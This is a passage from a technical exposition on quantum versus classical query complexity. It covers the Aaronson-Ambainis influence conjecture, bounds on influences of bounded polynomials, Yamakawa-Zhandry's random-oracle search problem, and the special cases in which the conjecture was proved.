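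*Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, by Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, strengthened the other part of the result in August 2026. Its theorem involves BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer with access to coin flips can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP are the versions of BPP and BQP for problems with a promise, where an algorithm only has to be right on inputs that satisfy the promise. If PromiseBPP equals PromiseBQP, then without an oracle, quantum computers have no superpolynomial advantage on any yes-or-no problem.

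They showed that separating BQP from average-case classical computation relative to a random oracle would require proving PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP. Their theorem assumed a hypothesis that follows from the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so it is now unconditional. This is a higher barrier than proving P ≠ P^#P, because a proof that PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP would also show that P ≠ P^#P, while the reverse isn't known. So anyone who wants to use a random oracle as evidence that quantum computers are more powerful on typical yes-or-no questions first has to prove that they are more powerful without an oracle.

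The improvement comes from choosing which bits to read by their query weight instead of their influence. Query weight measures how much of the quantum algorithm's querying goes to a given bit. A quantum computer can quickly estimate the combined query weight of any group of bits, so an algorithm can split the positions in half, discard groups with little weight, and continue splitting until it finds a single heavy bit. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions. If PromiseBPP = PromiseBQP, an ordinary computer can make the same estimates. To work with influences, Aaronson and Ambainis needed a much stronger power, the ability to solve counting problems.

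An implication in the opposite direction was already known: if BPP and BQP differ without an oracle, they also differ relative to a random one. Blanc and colleagues conclude that the two settings are approximately equivalent for this question. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill had proposed that complexity classes in general have the same relations with a random oracle as without one. This "random oracle hypothesis" turned out to be false, but it is nearly true for BPP and BQP.

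### Speedups that remain possible

The theorem does not affect Shor's factoring algorithm, which relies on the promise that a sequence is periodic. The number of queries is also a poor measure of how hard factoring is because, as Beals and colleagues observed, any computer can read an N-digit binary number with N queries. Shor's algorithm is faster in the computation that follows, which it completes in about N^2 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best known classical methods take a number of steps exponential in some power of N.

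The same goes for simulating molecules and materials, the original motivation for building quantum computers. The input is a short description of a physical system, and the difficulty is in calculating how the system behaves. Aaronson notes that such simulations generally don't depend on oracle algorithms. He and Ambainis had already set the simulations aside in their paper, along with related problems such as estimating properties of the solutions to large systems of linear equations.

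Polynomial speedups such as Grover's survive as well, and the theorem would even permit larger polynomial advantages on typical inputs.

Finally, the theorem applies only to problems with yes-or-no answers. It doesn't cover sampling tasks, in which a device has to produce random strings from a particular distribution. Many experiments that demonstrate a quantum advantage use these tasks. The theorem also doesn't cover search problems, where there may be many solutions and the task is to find one. For search problems, an exponential speedup is possible even with a random oracle.

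### An exponential speedup with a random oracle

Yamakawa and Zhandry (2022), in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure*, constructed such a search problem. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of codewords that differ from one another in many places. Each codeword has n symbols from an exponentially large alphabet. A random oracle assigns a bit to every symbol at every position, and the task is to find a codeword whose n symbols all have the bit 0. Anyone can check a proposed solution with n queries.

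Without the code, this would be trivial. An algorithm could try symbols at each position until it found one with the bit 0, which takes two tries on average. But the symbols found this way would almost certainly not form a codeword.

A classical algorithm can't do much better. After polynomially many queries, it has the oracle's bits for only a small set of symbols at each position. Yamakawa and Zhandry chose a code in which at most 2^(n^a) codewords, for some constant a below 1, can be built from such small sets. Each of these codewords is a solution with probability 2^(-n), so the chance that any of them is a solution is at most 2^(n^a - n). If n = 1,000 and a = 1/2, this bound is about 2^(-968). A more careful version of the argument covers algorithms that choose each query based on earlier answers.

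The quantum algorithm aims for an equal superposition of all solutions, since measuring it produces a random solution. Two related superpositions are easy to prepare:

- An equal superposition of all codewords is easy because the code is linear, meaning that sums of codewords are codewords.
- An equal superposition of all words whose symbols have the bit 0, whether or not they are codewords, can be built one position at a time. The algorithm queries the oracle on a superposition of all symbols, measures the resulting bit, and starts again if it is 1.

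The solutions are the words that appear in both superpositions, so the algorithm has to multiply the two lists of amplitudes entry by entry. A quantum computer can't do this directly, but a Fourier transform turns multiplication into a kind of addition. After the transform, the codewords become words c of another code, the dual code. The other superposition becomes random-looking noise e, in which about half the symbols are zero. The transform of the desired superposition is a superposition of the sums c + e.

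The algorithm therefore prepares c and e separately, adds them, and then must erase its separate records of c and e. It can do this if the sum determines both of them, and recovering them from the sum is the same task as correcting errors in a noisy message. Known decoding methods can handle this amount of noise for the dual code that Yamakawa and Zhandry used. Undoing the Fourier transform then gives the superposition of solutions. The hardest part of the proof was showing that rare decoding errors don't ruin the result, since the calculation could magnify them exponentially. Yamakawa and Zhandry used the randomness of the oracle to rule this out.

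The code comes from polynomials over finite fields, so the problem has a good deal of algebraic structure, but none of it is in the oracle.

Yamakawa and Zhandry also modified the problem so that the quantum algorithm succeeds for every oracle, not just for random ones. For yes-or-no problems, by contrast, the 1998 theorem rules out superpolynomial speedups whenever an algorithm has to work on every input.

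### Why this does not contradict the simulation theorem

Yamakawa and Zhandry's quantum algorithm returns a different solution almost every time it runs. The simulation theorem applies to each output bit separately and lets a classical algorithm estimate the probability that the bit is 1. Those probabilities don't reveal a solution. Suppose a problem's only solutions are 01 and 10, and a quantum algorithm returns each half the time. Each bit is then 1 with probability 1/2, as it would be if the solutions were 00 and 11.

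Asking only whether a solution exists doesn't help either. There are so many codewords that the answer is yes for nearly every random oracle, so a classical algorithm can answer yes without making any queries.

Every fast quantum algorithm for Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem must give unpredictable results. If one always returned the same solution for a given oracle, a classical algorithm could estimate the probability that each bit is 1, round it to 0 or 1, and assemble the solution with polynomially many queries, which Yamakawa and Zhandry proved impossible.

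"Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure" (2022) turns a problem that is easy for quantum computers but hard for classical ones into a test for randomness. A quantum device sends a solution to a verifier, who needs only an ordinary computer to check it. If the solution is correct, it must contain randomness, even if the device's manufacturer is dishonest. The verifier can then use a short private random string to extract a longer one that is almost perfectly random. In 2022 this guarantee depended on the simulation conjecture. The 2026 proof removes that assumption, but the guarantee still requires a random oracle. In practice, a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-2 would have to replace the oracle, and nobody has proved that the problem would then stay hard for classical computers.

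## Why did the early bounds stop at an exponential loss?

Two theorems had encouraged Aaronson and Ambainis, but the one from 2005 covers only Boolean-valued functions, and the one from 2006 loses a factor exponential in the degree. Researchers later found much shorter proofs of the exponential bound, and these show which step causes the loss.

### Boolean-valued functions

Suppose that f takes only the values 0 and 1. A decision tree for f is a classical algorithm that reads one bit at a time, uses the values it has seen to choose the next bit, and ends with the value of f. Its depth D is the largest number of bits it reads on any string. O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved in *Every decision tree has an influential variable* (2005) that some bit has influence at least

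4 × Pr[f = 1] × Pr[f = 0] / D.

The product of the two probabilities is the variance of f, so this is 4Var(f)/D. The Poincaré bound is 4Var(f)/n, so the theorem replaces n, the total number of bits, with D, the number that an algorithm has to read.

One short proof uses two independent random strings, x and y, and runs the tree on x. Let z be the string that agrees with x on the bits the tree read and with y on all the others. The tree would read the same bits on z and give the same answer, so f(z) = f(x). Then turn z into y by switching the bits the tree read to their values in y, one at a time, in the order the tree read them.

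Every string along the way is uniformly random, even for someone who knows which bit comes next. When it is bit i's turn, its new value differs from the old one half the time, so the switch changes f with probability Inf_i(f)/2. Overall, f(x) and f(y) differ with probability 2Var(f), and this can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate switches. Therefore

4Var(f) ≤ the sum over all i of Pr[the tree reads bit i] × Inf_i(f).

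The probabilities on the right add up to the average number of bits the tree reads, which is at most D. So some influence is at least 4Var(f)/D.

Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy showed that every Boolean-valued function of degree d has a decision tree of depth polynomial in d, and the argument uses this theorem to replace depth with degree. *Quantum speedups need structure* (2019) gives the depth as at most d^3, so some variable has influence at least a constant times Var(f)/d^3. This proves the conjecture for Boolean-valued functions.

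### Why acceptance probabilities are harder

Acceptance probabilities need not be 0 or 1. If they are always at most 1/3 or at least 2/3, they behave much like Boolean-valued functions, and many of the same techniques work for them, as Bačkurs and Bavarian (2013) point out in *On the sum of L1 influences*. But if a problem has a promise, the acceptance probability can be anything from 0 to 1 on strings that violate the promise.

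Rounding the probability to 0 or 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it can greatly raise the degree. For example, rounding turns the average of an odd number n of bits, which has degree 1, into the majority function, which has degree n.

The decision tree proof also fails, because its step f(z) = f(x) requires a few bits of x to determine the value of the function. A shallow tree that determined the value approximately on most strings would be enough. But the simulation conjecture claims exactly that such trees exist for quantum algorithms, so assuming they do would make the argument circular.

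Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues (2006), in *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube*, studied how much of a bounded function's Fourier weight, the sum of its squared coefficients, belongs to parities of more than k bits. Jean Bourgain had shown that for a Boolean-valued function this part is at least about 1/√k, unless the function is close to one that depends on only a few bits. For bounded functions, Dinur and colleagues could guarantee only about exp(-k^2 log k), up to a constant in the exponent, and they constructed examples showing that this is nearly the best possible. A proof of the conjecture therefore couldn't simply carry over Bourgain's estimate from Boolean-valued functions.

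### The first bound for every bounded polynomial

The same paper, which is not about quantum computing, contains the first general bound on influences. Dinur and colleagues proved that for every ε > 0, a bounded polynomial of degree d is within mean squared distance ε of a junta (a function that depends on only a few of its variables) on at most 2^O(d)/ε^2 bits.

Aaronson and Ambainis observed that this implies that some variable has influence at least Var(p)^3/2^O(d). If ε = Var(p)/2, averaging p over the bits outside the junta gives a function that keeps at least half the variance. By the Poincaré inequality, the influences of the junta's bits then add up to at least 2Var(p). The junta has at most 2^O(d)/Var(p)^2 bits, so at least one of them has the required influence.

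The theorem about juntas depends on a result about large values. A weighted sum of many random signs, each with a small weight, roughly follows a bell curve, so on some strings it takes values far from its mean. A bounded polynomial can't take such values. Dinur and colleagues showed that polynomials of higher degree with very small influences must also take large values somewhere.

However, the terms of higher degree might cancel the linear part on exactly those strings where it is large. The proof avoids this problem by adding noise to such a string x. For a noise parameter ρ between -1 and 1, each bit independently keeps its value with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and flips otherwise. This multiplies the contribution of each parity of k bits by ρ^k on average. The average value of the function after the noise is therefore a polynomial in ρ of degree at most d, whose linear coefficient is the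 linear part at x.

A one-variable polynomial with a large linear coefficient can't be small at every point of a suitable finite set. The average is therefore large for some noise rate ρ, so the function must be large on some string. A random restriction, which fixes a random subset of the variables to random values, extends the result to polynomials whose variance isn't mainly in the linear part.

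A polynomial must therefore leave the range from 0 to 1 if all its influences are below roughly Var(p)^2/C^d, for some constant C. Filmus, Hatami and colleagues (2014), in *On the sum of the L1 influences of bounded functions*, noted that using this directly, without going through juntas, improves the power of the variance from 3 to 2, but the loss in the degree is still exponential.

Aaronson and Ambainis pointed out that the bound still lets a classical algorithm simulate any T-query quantum algorithm on most inputs with 2^O(T) queries, all chosen in advance, by reading the bits of the junta. The number of queries doesn't depend on the input length. This was not obvious, because some promise problems need only a constant number of quantum queries, while the number of classical queries they need grows as a power of the input length. But the bound is too weak to rule out exponential speedups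 on typical inputs. If a quantum algorithm makes n queries, the bound allows the classical algorithm 2^O(n), and even Simon's problem needs only about 2^(n/2) classical queries.

### A shorter derivation

Later work made it possible to prove such a bound in four steps. Let M be the largest influence of any variable of p.

1. By the Poincaré inequality, 4Var(p) is at most the sum of the influences.
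2. Each influence is the square of its own square root, and that root is at most √M. The sum of the influences is therefore at most √M times the sum of their square roots.
3. The square root of each influence is at most e^(d-1) times the L1 influence of the same variable.
4. The L1 influences add up to at most d^2.

Together these give 4Var(p) ≤ √M × e^(d-1) × d^2, or

M ≥ 16Var(p)^2 / (d^4 × e^(2d-2)).

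For degree 1, this is 16Var(p)^2, the best possible bound. Flipping a given bit of a degree-1 polynomial always changes the value by the same amount, so the influence is the square of the L1 influence, and step 3 loses nothing. In higher degrees, the size of the change varies from string to string, and averaging the squares gives more weight to large changes than averaging the absolute values does.

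Step 3 uses the hypercontractive inequality, which Aline Bonami, Leonard Gross and William Beckner discovered independently. It implies that the root mean square of a polynomial of degree k is at most e^k times its mean absolute value. Up to sign, flipping bit i changes p by a polynomial of degree at most d - 1 in the other bits, so the factor in step 3 is e^(d-1).

### Adding up the L1 influences

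The first version of Aaronson and Ambainis's paper lacked the bound in step 4. This bound is harder to prove than the corresponding one for ordinary influences, whose sum has a simple formula in terms of Fourier coefficients. Bačkurs and Bavarian later used a construction by Yuval Filmus to remove the logarithmic factor from their bound of about d^3 log d. Filmus and colleagues then lowered the bound to d^2.

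A slightly weaker bound, 2d^2, has a short proof. Fix a string x and take all the bits whose flips would raise the value of p. Move these bits gradually through fractional values towards their opposites. Since p is linear in each bit separately, its value at a fractional point is an average of its values on bit strings, so it stays between 0 and 1.

Let t be the fraction of the way that the bits have moved. Along this path p is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, and its slope at the start is the sum of the increases that the individual flips would cause. If such a polynomial stays between 0 and 1 as t goes from 0 to 1, its slope is at most d^2 by Markov's inequality for polynomials (not the one for probabilities). The increases therefore add up to at most d^2. The same argument applies to the bits whose flips would lower the value, so the total for both groups is at most 2d^2. Filmus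 and colleagues treated both groups at once, using a version of Markov's inequality for many variables due to Yannis Sarantopoulos.

This bound applies at every string, and some strings essentially attain it. The L1 influences are averages over all strings, so their sum could be much smaller. Filmus and colleagues conjectured that the sum is at most d, which the parity of d bits attains. Proving this would improve the factor d^4 in the bound on M to d^2 but leave the exponential factor unchanged.

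### The published versions of the bound

Filmus and colleagues used essentially these steps for polynomials with enough symmetry that all the variables have the same influence. They showed that the variance of such a polynomial is at most a constant times d^4 × e^(2d)/n.

O'Donnell and Zhao (2015), in *Polynomial bounds for decoupling, with applications*, gave a short version of the argument for polynomials with two groups of variables, y and z, in which every term contains exactly one variable from y. If the bits are written as -1 and 1, the polynomial is a sum of terms y_i × g_i(z), where each g_i depends only on z. For any fixed z, we can choose the signs y_i to make every term nonnegative. Since the polynomial never exceeds 1, the absolute values of the g_i(z) must add up to at most 1. This replaces the d^2 in step 4 with 1, so the hypercontractive inequality is the only step whose loss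 depends on the degree. O'Donnell and Zhao also proved that if the conjecture holds for these polynomials, it holds for all bounded polynomials, and their argument recovers an exponential bound in general.

*On the Fourier spectrum of functions on Boolean cubes* (Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, 2017) states the bound as Var^2/(d^4 × e^(4d)) for functions with values between -1 and 1. For polynomials with values between 0 and 1, this becomes 16Var(p)^2/(d^4 × e^(4d)). In the paper's calculation, the line before the stated bound already gives the better factor e^(2d), the same rate as in the four steps.

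Their main theorem is about a different inequality, the Bohnenblust-Hille inequality, which limits the sizes of a bounded function's Fourier coefficients. They reduced the loss in that inequality from exponential to C^√(d log d), which grows more slowly than any exponential. They could do this because they were able to compare the root mean square with an average of q-th powers for a q close to 2. The hypercontractive loss is then (1/√(q-1))^d, which stays small if q approaches 2 as d grows. The calculation for influences has to separate out a single variable, which forces q = 1 and brings back a loss of about e^d.

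For polynomials of variance 1/4, the exponential four-step bound is stronger than Turturean's 2026 bound up to degree 7 and weaker from degree 8. At degree 100, it guarantees an influence of only about 10^-94, compared with 8 × 10^-17 from Turturean's theorem. Blanc and colleagues note that exponential bounds remained the best for general polynomials until Turturean's proof.

### Why a sharper inequality would not have helped

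The product x1x2...xd shows that the hypercontractive inequality can't avoid an exponential loss. This polynomial of degree d equals 1 on a fraction 2^-d of the strings and 0 on the rest. Its mean is therefore 2^-d, while its root mean square is 2^(-d/2), which is 2^(d/2) times larger. For d = 20, the mean is about one in a million and the root mean square about one in a thousand. The factor e^d in the general inequality may be larger than necessary, but no factor below 2^(d/2) works for every polynomial of degree d.

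The product satisfies the conjecture, since each of its variables has influence 2^(1-d), about twice the product's variance of just under 2^-d. But flipping a single input bit of a polynomial with large variance can change the polynomial's value by a similar product, and in those cases the four-step derivation fails.

The address function is an example. Its input consists of k address bits and 2^k data bits. The address bits spell out the number of one data bit, and the function's value is the value of that data bit. The function has degree k + 1 and variance 1/4. Flipping a data bit matters only if the address points to it, so each data bit has influence 2^-k. Those influences add up to 1, but their square roots add up to

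2^k × 2^(-k/2) = 2^(k/2).

For k = 20, that is 1,024, although the degree is only 21. Steps 3 and 4 bound this sum of square roots, but the sum can be exponential in the degree, so no improvement to those steps could make the final bound polynomial. The derivation loses too much in step 2, where it treats every bit as if it might have the largest influence.

The conjecture easily holds for the address function. Flipping an address bit selects a different data bit, which changes the value half the time, so each address bit has influence 1/2. A decision tree can compute the function by reading the k address bits and then the data bit they select. Its depth is k + 1, so the decision tree theorem guarantees an influence of at least 1/(k + 1). For k = 20, that is about 0.05, while the four-step derivation guarantees only about 2 × 10^-23.

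The decision tree theorem works because it weights each bit's influence by the probability that the tree reads it, so the million data bits together count for only one query. No substitute for the tree was known for general bounded polynomials until Turturean's proof, which used fractional certificates. These assign weights to the bits separately at each input.

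## For which kinds of polynomial was the conjecture proved first?

Before November 2026, every bound for general bounded polynomials lost a factor exponential in the degree. But from 2012 onwards, researchers proved the conjecture for several special classes, including polynomials in which all bits play the same role and polynomials that come from restricted kinds of quantum algorithm. Another theorem applies to what remains of a polynomial after most of its bits are set at random.

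Most of these results are easier to state if the bits take the values -1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The parity of a group of bits is then their product, and every function f is a sum of such products, each multiplied by a coefficient. Suppose that f has values between -1 and 1. Then p = (1 + f)/2 has values between 0 and 1, and two simple formulas hold:

- The influence of a bit on p is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the terms of f that contain the bit.
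- The sum of all the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant term, is the variance of f, which equals 4Var(p).

### Polynomials that treat all bits alike

The value of a symmetric polynomial depends only on how many of its input bits are 1. Escudero Gutiérrez (2023), in *Influences of Fourier Completely Bounded Polynomials and Classical Simulation of Quantum Algorithms*, lists these polynomials among the cases of the conjecture already known by then. A short argument shows why treating every bit equally helps to prove the conjecture for them.

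All n bits of a symmetric polynomial have the same influence, which is at least 4Var(p)/n by the Poincaré inequality. It is therefore enough to show that the variance is small when n is large. At any string, the increases that single flips would cause add up to at most d^2, and so do the decreases. If at least half of the bits are 0, flipping any of those zeros has the same effect, so each flip changes p by at most 2d^2/n. The same holds for the ones if they are in the majority. Adding or removing a single 1 therefore never changes p by more than 2d^2/n. Since the number of ones in a random string has variance n/4, Var(p) is at most

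(2d^2/n)^2 × n/4 = d^4/n.

So n is at most d^4/Var(p), and every bit has influence at least 4Var(p)^2/d^4.

Ashley Montanaro settled a less obvious case in 2012. The variables of a multilinear form come in k blocks, and every term is a product of k variables, one from each block. Montanaro's theorem covers bounded multilinear forms whose coefficients all have the same size, although their signs may differ. A small example with two blocks is

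f = (x1y1 + x1y2 + x2y1 - x2y2)/2.

If x1 = x2, this equals x1y1, and otherwise it equals x1y2, so its value is always 1 or -1. Each variable appears in two terms with coefficient 1/2 or -1/2, so each has influence 1/2.

The proof uses the Bohnenblust-Hille inequality, whose original version from 1931 concerns polynomials in complex variables. For a function of degree d with values between -1 and 1, the inequality says that the sum of |c|^(2d/(d+1)) over all coefficients c is at most B^(2d/(d+1)), where B depends on d but not on the number of bits. For d = 1 the exponent is 1, so the inequality bounds the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, a fact also used in the short proof of the conjecture for degree 1. As d grows, the exponent approaches 2, where the bound is trivial because the squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1.

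Take a form with k blocks of n variables each, in which all n^k coefficients have size a. The inequality then becomes

a × n^((k+1)/2) ≤ B.

The variance of f is a^2 × n^k, so it is at most B^2/n, and a form with many variables must have small variance. Each variable appears in n^(k-1) terms, so its influence is Var(f)/n, which is at least Var(f)^2/B^2. For multilinear forms, B grows only polynomially with k. *An m^2.943 Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (Slote, Tseng and Volberg, 2026) states Montanaro's bound as a constant times Var(p)^2/k^3 for every variable.

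### Equal coefficients without blocks

The same calculation works for polynomials without blocks if every product of d different bits appears in f with a coefficient of the same size. There are at least (n/d)^d such products, so every bit again has an influence of at least Var(f)^2/B^2. But for general polynomials on bits, the best known constant B was the C^√(d log d) of Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, which grows faster than any polynomial in d. In August 2026, *Tightness of and counterexamples to several quantum estimates* still listed a polynomial constant as an improvement that would settle the conjecture for an interesting class of polynomials.

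That improvement came within weeks. Daniel Pellegrino and Eduardo Teixeira had obtained a polynomial constant for complex polynomials. In *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube*, Ivanisvili (2026) adapted their method to bits and obtained a constant that is at most a fixed multiple of d^27.

Ivanisvili's proof compares bounded functions with their own restrictions. Let M be the largest value that a certain weighted measure of the coefficients can take for functions of degree at most d with values between -1 and 1. The argument has three steps:

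1. Terms with at most 11 bits contribute at most K × d^22 for some constant K, by Markov's inequality for polynomials.
2. For longer terms, colour every bit red or blue at random. With probability over 86 percent, each colour gets between a sixth and five sixths of a term's bits. Fixing all the bits of one colour leaves another function of the same kind, for which the measure is also at most M.
3. The hypercontractive inequality relates the coefficients of the long terms to those of the restricted functions. Because the colours divide the bits fairly evenly, it loses only a constant factor here, and the weights more than make up for the loss. The long terms contribute at most 3M/4.

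Together these steps give M ≤ K × d^22 + 3M/4, so M is at most 4K × d^22. Removing the weights adds a factor of d^5, which brings the exponent to 27.

Ivanisvili proved the conjecture for polynomials in which the size of a coefficient depends only on the number of bits in its term. The majority of three bits is an example. When the bits take the values -1 and 1, it is (x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2, so its coefficients have size 1/2 for single bits, 0 for pairs and 1/2 for the triple. The signs can vary freely, so the polynomial need not be symmetric. Every bit in such a polynomial has influence at least a constant times Var(p)^2/d^54.

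Slote and colleagues had been working on the same problem and learned of Ivanisvili's paper in early September. They lowered the exponent of the constant from 27 to 2.943 and the power of the degree in the influence bound from 54 to 14. Their theorem also allows the coefficients of terms with the same number of bits to differ by a factor of up to Λ, but the bound then shrinks by a factor of Λ^4. If some coefficients are twice as large as others, the bound is 16 times weaker.

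In all these classes every bit is influential. This is more than the conjecture requires, and it isn't true of bounded polynomials in general. In the address function, for example, only the address bits have much influence. The method also requires many terms. *Influence in Completely Bounded Block-multilinear Forms and Classical Simulation of Quantum Algorithms* (Bansal, Sinha and de Wolf, 2022) reports Ambainis's observation that some coefficients in Montanaro's forms may be zero, but the number of remaining terms must still be n raised to a power proportional to the degree. The address function has only about n^2 terms, however high its degree.

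These theorems don't lead to a simulation of quantum algorithms either, because reading bits makes the coefficients unequal. If x1 and x2 are both 1, the small form above reduces to y1 and no longer depends on y2.

### Amplitudes of restricted quantum algorithms

Simulating quantum algorithms requires the conjecture only for the polynomials that such algorithms produce, as long as fixing a bit always gives another polynomial of the same kind. In 2019 Srinivasan Arunachalam, Jop Briët and Carlos Palazuelos found a property that distinguishes these polynomials from other bounded ones.

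A block-multilinear form is a polynomial whose input bits are divided into blocks and whose terms each contain at most one bit from each block. Such forms arise from quantum algorithms that take d blocks of n bits as input and query each block once. A query multiplies the amplitude of position i by the i-th bit of the block, which is 1 or -1. The algorithm accepts if a final measurement finds one particular state. The amplitude T of that state is a polynomial whose terms each contain one bit from every block, and the acceptance probability is T^2. Fixing some of the bits in T leaves a block-multilinear form whose terms may have no bit from some blocks.

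T is an amplitude, so it always lies between -1 and 1, and it also meets a stronger condition. If we replace each bit with a matrix that never lengthens a vector, a query applies these matrices to different parts of the state. Neither the queries nor the fixed steps between them can lengthen the state, so the value of T becomes a matrix that never lengthens a vector. A form is called completely bounded if this holds for matrices of every size.

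The form (x1y1 + x1y2 + x2y1 - x2y2)/2 is bounded but not completely bounded. Complex numbers of absolute value 1 count as matrices of size 1, so we can set x1 = 1 and x2 = i, which turns the form into ((1 + i)y1 + (1 - i)y2)/2. Each coefficient has absolute value 1/√2, so a suitable choice of y1 and y2 makes the form equal √2. An algorithm of this type can therefore have the form as its amplitude only if we first divide the form by at least √2.

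Bansal and colleagues give a version of the address function made of k such choices in a row. Under the same substitution, its value is 2^(k/2), or 1,024 for k = 20. The function for which the four-step derivation of the exponential bound failed is therefore not completely bounded.

They proved that every completely bounded block-multilinear form of degree d has a variable of influence at least

16Var(p)^2 / (e × (d+1)^4).

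If every term contains a bit from every block, the last factor is only d + 1. The form is then a sum of terms x(i) × f_i, where x(1), ..., x(n) are the bits of the first block and each f_i depends on the other blocks. The influence of x(i) is the mean square of f_i. With ordinary bits, bounding the sum of the root mean squares of the f_i introduces the exponential factor from the hypercontractive inequality, as in O'Donnell and Zhao's argument.

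Bansal and colleagues avoided this loss by replacing the bits in the other blocks with large random unitary matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each f_i then becomes a matrix too. Results from free probability, a theory that describes large random matrices, show that this matrix stretches no vector by more than √(e(d+1)) times the root mean square of f_i. With suitable matrices for the first block, the contributions of all the f_i point in the same direction, so the square roots of the influences in that block add up to at most √(e(d+1)). Since the influences themselves add up to Var(f), the largest is at least Var(f)^2/(e(d+1)).

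A completely bounded polynomial stays completely bounded when some of its bits are fixed, so the theorem also gives a simulation. A classical algorithm can estimate the acceptance probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs, using a number of queries proportional to d^5/(ε^8 × δ^5).

One problem that such quantum algorithms can solve is k-fold Forrelation. In its simplest version, with k = 2, the input consists of two strings x and y of n bits, and the amplitude is

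T = n^(-3/2) × (the sum of ±x_i y_j over all i and j),

where the pattern of signs is that of the Fourier transform. T measures how closely x matches the Fourier transform of y. For a fixed k, a quantum algorithm needs a constant number of queries for this problem or its variants, while a classical one needs about n^(1-1/k). With k = 3 and a million bits per block, that is about 10,000.

The advantage disappears on random inputs. The sum for k = 2 has n^2 terms, each with squared coefficient 1/n^3, so T has variance 1/n and is nearly always close to 0. A classical algorithm can therefore answer no without reading any of the input. Each bit has influence 1/n^2, the square of T's variance.

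The theorem does not extend to all quantum algorithms, because an ordinary algorithm queries the same string z every time. Treating each query as if it went to a separate copy of z does give a completely bounded form. Arunachalam, Briët and Palazuelos also proved a converse, that every such form of degree 2T with a bit from each block in every term comes from a T-query algorithm in this way. But a simulation that works on most inputs to the form could still fail on every input where the copies agree, and those are the only inputs that the original algorithm can receive. With two copies of a 100-bit string, the copies agree on only one input in 2^100.

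### Repeated queries to the same string

Escudero Gutiérrez changed the matrix test so that it applies to a single string. It uses one matrix A(i) for each bit, one more for the constant 1, and two vectors u and v of length 1. No matrix may lengthen a vector. The matrices must also respect the rule that the square of a bit is 1, since bits here take the values -1 and 1. For example, x1x1x2x3 and x5x2x3x5 both equal x2x3, so applying A(1)A(1)A(2)A(3) to v and taking the inner product with u must give the same number as doing this with A(5)A(2)A(3)A(5).

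These numbers then replace the products of bits in f. If the result never exceeds 1 in absolute value, f is Fourier completely bounded. Escudero Gutiérrez showed that a polynomial f of degree at most 2T satisfies this condition, for products of 2T matrices, if and only if some T-query quantum algorithm accepts every string x with probability (1 + f(x))/2.

This led to a weaker conjecture, that every Fourier completely bounded polynomial has an influential variable. It would still imply the simulation conjecture, since a polynomial stays Fourier completely bounded when a bit is fixed. Escudero Gutiérrez proved the weaker conjecture for homogeneous polynomials, whose terms all contain the same number of bits. Their largest influence M is at least Var(f)^2, or 16Var(p)^2, whatever the degree, which is the same bound as for polynomials of degree 1. The parity of two bits, which a quantum algorithm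 can compute with one query, attains this bound, since f = x1x2 has variance 1 and both bits have influence 1.

The proof constructs matrices from the coefficients of f. Write c_S for the coefficient of the product of the bits in a set S. Besides the starting vector v, there is a vector e_S of length 1 for every set S of fewer than d bits, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The matrix A(i) acts as follows:

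- It turns v into the sum of c_S/√M times e_(S without i), over all sets S of d bits that contain i.
- It removes i from e_S if i is in S, and otherwise turns e_S into zero.

The squared length of A(i)v is the influence of bit i divided by M, which is at most 1, so the matrices satisfy the length condition. Applying the matrices for the d bits of a set S to v, in any order, gives c_S/√M times u, where u is the vector for the empty set. A product that repeats a bit gives 0. Replacing each product of bits in f with the corresponding number gives the sum of c_S^2/√M, which is Var(f)/√M. Since f is Fourier completely bounded, this is at most 1, so M ≥ Var(f)^2.

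The same construction improves the theorem of Bansal and colleagues on completely bounded block-multilinear forms. The bound rises to 16Var(p)^2/d^2, or to 16Var(p)^2 if every term contains a bit from each block, and the proof no longer uses random matrices. Forrelation shows that the second bound is the best possible.

The method fails if f has terms of different degrees. Because x1x1 = 1, the product x2x3 equals x1x1x2x3, so the vector that A(1) makes from v must include coefficients of terms that don't contain bit 1. Its squared length is then the whole variance instead of the influence of bit 1, and dividing by that length shows only that the variance is at most 1. Most acceptance probabilities have terms of different degrees, and even a homogeneous polynomial usually gets them once the simulation has read a bit. For example, if x1 = 1, x1x2 + x3x4 becomes x2 + x3x4.

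### Random restrictions

Bhattacharya (2024), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture Is True for Random Restrictions*, proved a theorem that covers nearly all bounded polynomials but doesn't find an influential variable of the polynomial itself. It concerns random restrictions that leave each bit free with probability log d/(C1 × d), where C1 is a constant. If Var(p) is at least 1/d, then with probability at least

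Var(p) × log d / (50 × C1 × d),

the remaining polynomial has a variable of influence at least Var(p)^2/d^C2, for another constant C2. For a polynomial of degree 1,000 and variance 1/4, the guaranteed probability is at most about 1 in 29,000, even if C1 is only 1. This is small but not exponentially small.

The restriction helps because it shortens the terms. In a product of d bits, only about log d/C1 bits stay free on average. The junta theorem of Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues also holds with a number k in place of the degree, provided that terms with more than k bits contribute little. With k = log d, the junta depends on 2^O(k) bits, which is polynomial in d.

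However, their theorem requires the contribution of the longer terms to be below about exp(-k^2 log k), which for k = log d is smaller than any fixed power of 1/d. A random restriction reduces that contribution only to a fixed power of 1/d, and a more drastic restriction would remove nearly all of the variance. The known example of a function that needs such a strict condition has the highest possible degree, though, and Bhattacharya weakened the condition to about 1/(C^k × d^C) for functions of degree d.

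This improvement relies on a limit on how much a bounded polynomial's value can change when bits are flipped. Flipping separate groups of bits, one group at a time and always from the same starting string, changes the value by at most 6d^2 in total. If the terms with at most k bits depended on too many variables, Bhattacharya could find separate groups whose changes add up to more than this. With high probability, a random restriction is therefore close to a function of polynomially many bits, and if it also has enough variance, one of those bits is influential. The condition Var(p) ≥ 1/d ensures that restrictions with enough variance are more common than restrictions that are not close to such a function.

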